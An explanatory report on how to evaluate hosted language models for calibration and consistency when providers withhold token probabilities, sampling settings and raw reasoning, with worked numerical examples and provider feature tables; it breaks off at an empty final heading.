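# Evaluating hosted language models when token probabilities, temperature and raw reasoning are withheld

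## What a hosted language model computes and what its interface returns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all generate text by running such a network repeatedly. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of trained numbers in the network, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and inspect each step of the calculation. The most capable models of late 2026 are mostly hosted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive replies. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which the provider handles the computing and the customer receives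 text but cannot inspect or change what happens inside the model.

Evaluating a hosted language model means testing how often it is right, whether its confidence is reliable, whether its scores hold when a test is repeated, and how often it does something harmful. External evaluators (people or organizations outside the provider) do part of this work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AI companies increasingly rely on their results before releasing a model, but often give them limited access and little time. The network computes far more than the interface returns, and the missing numbers are often the ones an evaluator would want. Following one request through the system shows where those numbers arise.

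### From a prompt to the next token

The system first splits the prompt into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model takes as input and produces as output. English tokens match words fairly closely, but words in other languages split into more tokens. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

The network then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Scores can be any real number, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

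The system then has to pick a token. Always picking the most likely one (greedy decoding) produces generic and often repetitive text, according to *Large Language Models*, a chapter in an earlier draft of the textbook. If the system instead picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, each odd token is unlikely, but there are so many of them that it picks one often enough to spoil sentences. The temperature and top-p settings allow a compromise between these two methods.

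Temperature, *T*, divides every score before the softmax. With scores sᵢ, the probability of token *i* becomes

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.867. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives the same result as greedy decoding. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* at 0.9, "maybe" is dropped because "yes" and "no" already add up to 0.910.

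Some interfaces also accept a token bias, a number that the user adds to one token's score before the draw. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page gives a range from −100 to 100, where the extremes should ban or force the token. A bias of *b* multiplies the token's odds by *e* to the power *b*, so a bias of 1 on "maybe" raises its probability from 0.090 to 0.212.

| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, bias of 1 on "maybe" |
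|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.731 | 0.576 |
| no | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.269 | 0.212 |
| maybe | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.212 |

The network's scores before any bias are the same in every column, and the columns differ only in how those scores are processed. A user who sees only the drawn token needs many repeats to tell the columns apart. The zero matters most to anyone looking for rare behaviour, because once top-p has cut a token at some point in a text, repeated sampling will never produce it there, even though the model gave it a 9% chance.

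After drawing a token, the system appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model generates a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit.

### The probability of a whole answer

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the loop with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" has been added. The probability of getting both is the product, 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.339. The same rule applies to a reply of any length. *AdaptThink* (2025) writes the probability of a response as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens.

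The product of many token probabilities shrinks fast. A text of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of about 0.006. Programs therefore add the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. In the example, −0.821 and −0.261 sum to −1.082, the logarithm of 0.339. For this reason, interfaces that report token probabilities give them as log-probabilities.

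The probability that a model gives a particular answer is also the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Evaluators can avoid computing this sum by using prefill, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The answer is (", and having the model continue from there. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the next token should then be a letter. If the interface returns the probabilities of all four letters, a single request gives the model's probability for each option.

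When an interface returns only text, an evaluator has to estimate token probabilities by sampling. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes sending the same context *m* times and estimating a token's probability as the share of the *m* draws that produced it. For a token with a true probability of 0.245, a hundred draws give an estimate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, whereas a log-probability would give the exact figure. The method works less well for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.016 has about a one in five chance of never appearing in a hundred draws, in which case the estimate is zero and has no logarithm. Charnock and colleagues note more generally that log-probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's capabilities and tendencies more accurately than sampling does.

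Counting measures the distribution after the provider's settings have changed it. At a temperature of 0.5, the frequency of "yes" settles near 0.867, however many samples the evaluator draws. An evaluator who knows the temperature *T* can undo this for a single token by raising each frequency to the power *T* and rescaling. The counts cannot be corrected for a top-p cut, because the discarded tokens never appear in them.

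### What changes in a reasoning model

Most leading models now write out long reasoning before they answer. *AdaptThink* describes the usual layout, in which an opening marker is followed by a long run of exploration and self-checking, a closing marker, and then the solution. The network generates all of these parts as tokens in the same loop. The reasoning can be far longer than the answer. OpenAI says it can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which its API does not show but the customer pays for. Raw reasoning is the full text of what the model writes before the answer. A reasoning summary is a shorter text that the provider returns in its place.

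Since the system draws each token of the working-out at random, two runs of one prompt take different routes and may end in different answers. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over every route the model might have taken. Write *x* for the prompt, *r* for a working-out and *a* for the answer:

P(a|x) = Σᵣ P(r|x) · P(a|r,x)

Each chain of reasoning is weighted by how likely the model is to produce it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) both give this formula and distinguish the resulting probability of an answer from the probability the model would assign if it answered straight away. The two can differ a lot, since otherwise the reasoning would serve little purpose.

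To see how the average behaves, suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model has only three ways of working it out.

| Working-out | Chance that the model produces it | Chance of answer A after it | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.588 |

The model answers A about 59% of the time, even though its likeliest single working-out leads almost always to B. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes this situation in general terms: an answer can be probable because many plausible routes support it together, while no one route dominates. A rule that always followed the likeliest working-out would return B nearly every time. Its results would be very repeatable, and they would misreport what the model usually does. (Temperature zero is not exactly that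 rule, since it picks the likeliest token at each step and can miss the likeliest working-out as a whole, but it carries the same danger.)

A high probability on a reasoning model's answer token mostly reflects that the working-out has already determined the answer. *PiCSAR* (2025) splits the log-probability of one complete run into the sum of two terms, log P(r|x) for the reasoning and log P(a|r,x) for the answer that follows it. An interface that returned probabilities for the visible answer only would supply just the second term. In the invented case, a run that took working-out 2 would show A at 0.98, and a run that took working-out 1 would show B at 0.95. Both values suggest near-certainty and are far from 0.588.

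Even an evaluator who has the token probabilities or the weights must repeat the run, because there are far too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over. The probabilities still help, since averaging P(a|r,x) over the runs gives a more precise estimate than counting the answers, but the gain can be small. With a hundred runs of the invented example, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points for counting and 4.4 for averaging. Most of the uncertainty comes from which chain of reasoning the model samples, and the answer's token probability doesn't reduce that. If a model answers without reasoning first, the answer's log-probability replaces all hundred runs.

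### Full weights, partial outputs and text alone

Researchers describe levels of access with terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access, including to the weights, and allows further training. The paper also describes de facto white-box access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. An evaluator who has the weights on their own machine can see all the scores, set any temperature, use any prefill and read the raw reasoning in full.

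Some early commercial interfaces gave users partial access to token probabilities and sampling controls. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) lists versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 that returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users bias the choice of tokens, while Anthropic's Claude 2.1 did neither. La Malfa and colleagues record that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could also set the temperature through the API.

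The leading models of late 2026 mostly come with three restrictions, each of which gets in the way of a different kind of measurement.

When the interface returns text without token probabilities, the evaluator can't see how likely the alternatives were. This makes it harder to measure calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, because the most direct record of confidence is missing. The evaluator has to rely on the confidence expressed in the model's replies or on how often repeated runs agree. Estimates of rare behaviour are probably affected even more, because the evaluator has to count occurrences, and counts are least reliable when the event almost never happens.

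Amazon Web Services' page *Claude Fable 5.1* says that the model's temperature must be set to 1.0 or left unset. The evaluator cannot reduce the randomness, so scores vary between runs and repeatable results require more runs. A lower temperature might not have removed all the variation, since La Malfa and colleagues cite reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave varying outputs even at temperature zero. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, which makes it the most convenient fixed value for evaluators who estimate those probabilities by counting sampled outputs. Some interfaces have also removed prefill; Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a request containing a prefill returns an error.

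When an interface withholds raw reasoning, the evaluator sees the answer and at most a summary of the model's reasoning. This makes it harder to find out why a model succeeded or failed, such as whether it lacked the knowledge, made a calculation error, or could have answered but declined. Charnock and colleagues list raw reasoning as a black-box method, alongside plain querying, and place log-probabilities and control over sampling one level deeper. By that classification, an evaluator who gets only summaries lacks part of the shallowest level of access.

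## Checking which outputs and settings a provider allows

An evaluation starts with a list of the outputs and settings that the endpoint allows, because a test that needs token probabilities or a temperature of zero will fail if they are unavailable. An endpoint is the address to which a program sends one kind of request. A provider usually runs several, and they can differ in what they accept and return even for the same model. Evaluators can draft the list from the provider's documentation and correct it with a few test requests.

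### What the documentation allows

The table shows what providers had documented as of early December 2026. "Not stated" means the provider's guide to those models does not mention the item.

| Provider and models | Token probabilities | Temperature and top-p | Token bias | Prefill | Reasoning off | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Not stated | Not stated | No | Summary |
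| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Summary |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | No | Error unless left at default | Not stated | No | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels | Summary on request |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Probably as for Opus 5 | Not stated | No | No | Summary on request |
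| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Ignored | Not stated | Error | No | Summary |
| Google: Gemini 4 (Neon, Hydrogen, Carbon, Argon) | Not stated | Google says to remove them | Not stated | Google says to remove it | No | Summary |
| Open-weight model on the evaluator's own server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model | Full text |

OpenAI ties most of these items to reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability parameters from any request whose effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so neither offers these parameters in any configuration. The guide covers the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models but not GPT-6.2, which an evaluator would have to test directly. Support for token bias is also uncertain. OpenAI's general reference page still describes it,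 and the GPT-6 guide does not list it among the parameters to remove.

Anthropic has never returned token probabilities, and it stopped supporting prefill with its Claude 4.6 models, according to an overview that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum*. It dropped the sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Requests to Claude Opus 5 also fail with a 400 error (invalid request) if they set temperature or top-p to anything but the default. These limits very probably apply to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 too, because Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* does not mention restoring the settings, and Amazon documents the same limit on temperature for Claude Fable 5.1.

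The option to turn reasoning off is also disappearing from Anthropic's larger models. The per-model table in Anthropic's *Thinking* shows that Opus 5 accepts a request to disable reasoning at "high" effort or below, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 always return an error. Among the smaller models, Haiku 5.5 still accepts the request. Sonnet 5.5 rejects it but has another setting that turns off reasoning before the reply.

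In under a year, Google went from recommending a temperature to withdrawing the setting. Its *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommended a temperature of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. In May 2026, users in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* noticed that the controls had gone from Google's web interface, though one reported that the API still allowed changes. On 21 July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens). For Gemini 4, Google tells users to remove all three from their requests, along with prefilled turns and the penalties that make repeated tokens less likely. Gemini 4's lowest reasoning level is "low". Requesting the older "minimal" level, which never guaranteed that a Gemini 3 model would skip reasoning, now returns an error.

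Google removed token probabilities from newer Gemini models with less notice. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug. Google staff answered in August 2026 that the interface was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but since 18 September Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. The 1 December entry in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records a plan to route requests for 2.5 models to other models.

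The available outputs depend on the endpoint as well as the model. LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found that Google's newer Interactions API had no field for token probabilities, although the older endpoint did. Google staff replied that the omission was intentional. An evaluator who moves to a newer endpoint can therefore lose an output that is still available for the same model through another endpoint.

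Evaluators avoid most of these limits when they run an open-weight model themselves. vLLM's *Gemma 4 Usage Guide* explains how to serve Google's open Gemma 4 models with vLLM, a free program for running language models. A company that hosts an open-weight model puts its own interface in front of it, so the evaluator has to check that interface separately.

Closed models don't always return even a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic's newest models leave the summary field empty unless the user asks for a summary, and O'Reilly reports that OpenAI supplies summaries only to users who have given it a valid government ID. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, does not guarantee a summary for every request. It also warns that extracting the raw reasoning by other means may breach its policy and lead to suspension. Anthropic may refuse a request to include the model's internal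 reasoning in the reply, and it labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". A common test instruction such as "write out your full reasoning first" could trigger such refusals, and a scoring script that doesn't check the label would count them as wrong answers.

Second-hand tables of features go out of date quickly. O'Reilly's overview lists Google as returning the 20 most likely tokens, which is no longer true of Gemini 3.x. *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes* lists Claude Opus 4.8 as giving full control of temperature and supporting prefill, although Anthropic had already withdrawn both. Providers' own pages can also be out of date. The example code in Google's *Content generation parameters* still sets a temperature of 0. In another guide, Google tells users to remove the sampling settings but also includes a tip to experiment with adjusting them.

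### Rejected settings and ignored settings

An interface can reject a request that includes an unsupported setting and return an error, as Anthropic's does for temperature. The run stops, and the evaluator knows at once that the setting is unavailable. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library raises an error before the request leaves the user's computer.

A provider can also accept a request and ignore the setting. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k but returns errors for penalties and prefilled turns. Schmalbach, a developer, points out that code containing the old settings keeps getting replies, so nothing prompts anyone to fix it. Google has said that later generations will return an error for the ignored settings, but its Gemini 4 migration guide does not specify whether those models already do. Neon, which resells access to several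 models, lists temperature as supported for Gemini 4 Argon on one endpoint and unsupported on another. "Supported" there could mean that the setting works or only that the request goes through.

If an interface ignores the temperature setting, an evaluator who tests a model at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 has run the same test three times at the provider's fixed temperature. Suppose the model gives harmful replies 2.1%, 1.9% and 2.2% of the time. These similar rates give some information about variation between runs, but they aren't evidence that the model's safety is independent of temperature. Wrongly assuming that the setting was applied can also make a single run "at temperature zero" look more repeatable than it is, and it spoils comparisons with a second model that did apply the setting.

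Whether a setting triggers an error can depend on the route a request takes. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, while the same values sent straight to Anthropic produce an error. Until 22 June 2026 it also ignored one of its own settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models, so anyone who used that setting to compare low and high effort would have seen no difference. In other cases OpenRouter replaces the requested value with another, such as "minimal" with "low".

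A setting can also stop working without any change to the script. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Code that sets the temperature to 0 for the older model still runs, but the newer model ignores the setting.

Missing outputs can also be hard to notice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user requested token probabilities in several ways from four OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, with reasoning off. When the user set only the number of alternative tokens to return, all four requests succeeded but returned no probabilities. Setting only a different field returned the probability of the chosen token. Setting both fields and asking for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused a general server error on the other three. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error on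 its smaller version. These models are no longer OpenAI's newest, but the thread shows why an evaluator should check that the field contains numbers, and why one server error does not prove that a provider has withdrawn an output.

A reply may list a setting that the model did not use. Microsoft publishes a sample GPT-5 reply that lists temperature and top-p as 1.0. One user in the OpenAI thread reported that the API had earlier accepted only 0.98 for top-p, and suspected that it had since begun to ignore users' values without notice. If that is right and top-p is still 0.98, the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 2% of the probability at each step, can never appear.

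### Testing whether a setting works

To find out whether temperature has any effect, the evaluator can send one open-ended prompt many times at the lowest and highest values the interface accepts, then compare how varied the replies are. "Name one animal, in one word" is a suitable prompt because it has many acceptable answers and a program can compare them easily. The evaluator should keep all other settings the same and alternate between the two values, so that a change in the service partway through affects both batches.

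Suppose a model without reasoning gives single-token answers, and at a temperature of 1 it answers "octopus" 40% of the time and each of six other animals 10% of the time. Dividing the scores by the temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling. At a temperature of 2, the share of "octopus" therefore falls to 25% and each of the others rises to 12.5%.

| Temperature sent | "Octopus" in 20 replies if the setting works | "Octopus" in 20 replies if the interface ignores it |
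|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 8 |
| 1 | about 8 | about 8 |
| 2 | about 5 | about 8 |

Twenty replies at each extreme are more than enough here. If the interface ignored the setting, the chance of getting "octopus" 20 times in a row would be 0.4 to the power 20, or about one in 90 million. Most of the evidence comes from the replies at the low temperature. Telling a temperature of 2 from a temperature of 1 would take around 200 replies at each, because with 20 the difference between 25% and 40% is only about one standard error. An interface that accepts only a narrow range of temperatures therefore needs a larger test.

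If the replies are less clear-cut, the evaluator can calculate the share of all reply pairs within each batch that match. To check whether a difference between the batches could be due to chance, a program can randomly reassign all the replies to two new batches, recalculate the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, the setting probably works.

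If nearly all the replies match in both batches, the prompt is too narrow to reveal anything and the evaluator should try another. Replies can vary at temperature zero even when the interface applies the setting. Google acknowledges that small variations remain possible there, and in a reasoning model a small early difference can grow over thousands of tokens. The evaluator should therefore compare how much the replies vary in each batch. If the difference between the batches is much smaller than expected, the service may have replaced an extreme value with a milder one.

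Other settings have simpler tests:

- For top-p, repeat the same test with a value near 0 and a value of 1, leaving temperature alone.
- For token bias, give a large positive bias to a token that would make no sense as an answer. If the setting works, that token should fill the reply.
- For prefill, supply the first half of an unusual sentence and see whether the model continues it or starts afresh.
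- For reasoning effort, compare the number of reasoning tokens at the lowest and highest levels. The sample replies that Microsoft prints include this count even though the reasoning itself is absent.

Checking whether a Claude model reasoned at all takes more care. If a user switches reasoning on or off partway through a reply, such as between a tool call and its result, the API silently disables reasoning for that request. Anthropic advises checking the response for the block that marks reasoning. But the model may also skip reasoning on an easy question, so the check needs a question hard enough to require it.

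### Probabilities from a model with reasoning turned off

Some OpenAI models return token probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none". An evaluator can't rely on these probabilities to describe the model as people normally use it, because the probability of an immediate answer can be far from the probability of the same answer after reasoning.

In the previous section's invented example, the model answered A about 59% of the time after reasoning. The same model might give A a probability of 0.30 when it has to answer immediately. If A is correct, an evaluator who compared the 0.30 with the reasoning mode's accuracy would conclude that the model is underconfident. That conclusion would come from mixing two modes that could each be well calibrated.

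The modes also differ in ways unrelated to confidence. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 with reasoning off sometimes writes a tool request as ordinary text, so no program acts on it, or leaves internal formatting tags in its reply. With reasoning off, Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the user also asks for output in a fixed data format. A test of a software agent could record any of these errors as a lack of ability.

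Measurements with reasoning off are still useful when a product runs the model that way, or for finding out how much reasoning improves the answers. They can't replace measurements of GPT-6 Astra, which can't run with reasoning off. Using GPT-6 Luna's probabilities instead would change both the model and the reasoning mode.

An evaluator can accidentally test a model in the wrong reasoning mode. OpenAI's older Chat Completions endpoint lets GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna call functions only at effort "none", so a test of tool use through that endpoint measures them without reasoning. Defaults also change between versions, so identical code can run different models under different conditions. When a request does not mention reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 runs without it, Opus 5 runs with it at "high" effort, and Opus 5.5 runs with it at "medium".

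### What to record

An inventory describes one route to one model on one date. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026, and by 1 December, as Releasebot records, it had announced that the model would leave the menu of its developer website on 15 December. Someone who reads the evaluation later may have no way to repeat the tests, so the record should be complete enough to interpret without them:

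- Model version: the exact identifier in the request, and any identifier in the reply. A provider may change the model behind a name.
- Date: the first and last day of testing, and the date of each documentation page the evaluator relied on.
- Endpoint: the provider's name for it, the region, and the version of the software library that sent the requests.
- Intermediary: any reseller, cloud platform or routing service between the evaluator and the provider, with its own settings. If the service can pass a refused request to another model, note whether that option was on and which model replied.
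- Parameters sent: one complete request, including the reasoning effort. For anything left out, give the default that applied that day.
- Parameters honoured: for each setting, whether the interface applied it, rejected it, ignored it or replaced it, with the test prompt, the number of replies and the result. Mark a setting that nobody tested as "untested", even if the documentation lists it as supported.
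- Outputs returned: whether token probabilities and reasoning summaries contained anything, and in what share of the replies.

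## Measuring calibration when token probabilities are hidden

A model is calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Measuring this requires a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct. The judgment usually comes from an answer key, so a restricted interface doesn't affect it, but the confidence is harder to get without token probabilities.

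### Scoring confidence against correctness

Ten invented answers are enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
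| 10 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

At a confidence of 0.9, four of the five answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. At 0.6, one of the three answers is right (a gap of 0.267), and at 0.2, neither of the two answers is right (a gap of 0.2). Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.267 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.17. Confidence exceeds accuracy in all three bins, so the model looks overconfident.

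The Brier score is the average of the squared errors in the last column, here 0.181. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0.

A model can get an ECE of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Half the answers in the table are right, so a constant confidence of 0.5 would look perfectly calibrated without showing which answers to trust. The Brier score would get worse, rising from 0.181 to 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

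Many studies also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in 21 of them, so AUROC is 0.84. The constant forecaster gets 0.5. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, because it measures how well confidence ranks the answers, not how well calibrated the confidences are.

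Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is statistically biased. The top bin in the table shows one cause of the bias. Five answers can't be exactly 90% correct, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a gap of at least 0.1 there. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. An ECE from a few hundred questions split into many bins can be mostly noise.

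### Reading the option probabilities

If the interface returns token probabilities, an evaluator can get the model's confidence on a multiple-choice question with little extra work, by rescaling the probabilities of the option letters to sum to 1. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.03, the model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.62 / 0.96, or about 0.65.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report includes the best-known calibration plot based on token probabilities. It shows accuracy against the probability the model gave its answer letters, so a calibrated model lies on the diagonal. GPT-4 was close to the diagonal before reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training on people's ratings) and further from it afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports and model cards of nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude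 Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Anyone who wants a calibration figure for these models therefore has to measure it, usually without token probabilities.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence is the substitute for token probabilities that takes the least compute. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) that asks for the model's best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. A program extracts both, compares the guess with the answer key, and treats the stated probability as the model's confidence. This method works on any interface that returns text and needs only one run per question.

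*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning from confidence stated after the answer. The first is an estimate of how often the model would solve such a question, while the second is a judgment of the particular reasoning and answer it produced. An evaluator who mixes the two formats is averaging estimates of different things.

Asking a model for its confidence alongside its answer can also alter its reasoning and lower its accuracy on mathematics, according to earlier evidence cited in *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Running some of the questions without the confidence request would show whether this happens. Asking in a follow-up message avoids this problem but may introduce another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work showing that chat models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer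 attributed to the user. A follow-up should therefore leave the answer in the model's turn of the conversation.

Some replies contain no usable confidence number. In one experiment with four small open models, a program failed to find a confidence in roughly 5% to 7% of replies from two of them. In Kim and Kang's tests, the worst failure rate was about 10%, in a case where long answers often hit the length limit before the probability appeared. If the evaluator drops these replies, the score covers only the questions on which the model kept to the format, and those questions may be easier than the rest.

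A more serious problem is that models use little of the confidence scale. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three small open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. The confidences clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong. Training that rewarded calibration did not fully fix this. One model trained that way had a 39.1% lower success rate on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

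A model that nearly always gives 90% as its confidence will look well calibrated on a test where it gets 90% right, but will have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.4 on one where it gets 50% right. Because a single ECE figure from an easy benchmark mostly reflects how easy the benchmark was, an evaluator should include questions hard enough for the model to fail often, and report accuracy next to the calibration error.

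### The agreement rate

An evaluator can also count how often the model gives the same answer, instead of relying on its stated confidence. The evaluator runs the question once and grades that answer, then runs it several more times and records the share of new answers that match the first. Answers that are numbers or letters are easy to compare. For free text, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, used a separate language model to check whether each answer implied the other.

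A reasoning model generates new reasoning on every run, so the agreement rate estimates the probability of an answer averaged over the different lines of reasoning the model could produce. A single final token can't provide that average. The agreement rate is not necessarily the probability that the answer is right, because a model that has learned a common misconception can give the same wrong answer in 20 runs out of 20.

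If 14 of 20 further runs match the graded answer, the agreement rate is 0.70, and the exact 95% interval for the underlying probability runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take more than 300 runs of this one question.

This noise doesn't average out in a calibration plot, and it distorts the top of the scale most. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time on a set of questions and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated on them. But about 12% of those questions will show 20 matches out of 20 by chance. They fall in the bin for a confidence of 1.00, where the model is right only 90% of the time, so it appears overconfident by ten points. No question can show more than 20 matches, so there are no errors in the other direction to offset this one.

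The size of the effect depends on the mix of questions. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, questions with *n* matches in *n* runs have an average true probability of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). A perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in the top bin is then 0.86 with five runs, 0.95 with 20 and 0.99 with 100, even though its measured confidence is 1.00 each time. The same effect makes the model look underconfident at the bottom of the scale.

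Counting the graded run among the matches makes the bias worse, because that run always agrees with itself. Using the most common answer's share of the runs as the confidence also makes it worse. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent one will on average take 59% of 20 runs, only because the evaluator chose it after seeing the counts.

Splitting the runs removes most of the problem. The evaluator sorts questions into bins using ten of the 20 runs, then calculates each bin's average confidence from the other ten. Because the two sets of runs are independent, luck in the first doesn't affect the confidence calculated from the second. In the evenly spread case, questions with ten matches out of ten in the first half would have an average confidence of 0.917 in the second half, which is also how often a calibrated model would be right on them.

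Zollo and colleagues extend this idea with a check that needs only two runs per question and no answer key. One pair of runs shows only whether two answers agree, which reveals almost nothing about how consistently the model answers that question. Averaged over many questions, however, the pairs give an unbiased estimate of the average agreement rate. If an evaluator collects all the questions on which a model stated 90% confidence and finds that second runs agree only 75% of the time, the stated confidence does not match the model's own behaviour.

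The same paper uses such pairs to correct a confidence score, by fitting a rising step function that converts each raw score into an expected agreement rate. In a version for interfaces without token probabilities, a small open model processed the prompt and response to produce the raw score, and this version reached an ECE of 0.083. The paper concludes that the approach extends to proprietary models, but its tests used open models, and the responses included the full reasoning, which the hosted models mostly withhold. It is not yet known whether the method works as well with only an answer and a summary.

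### Threshold queries

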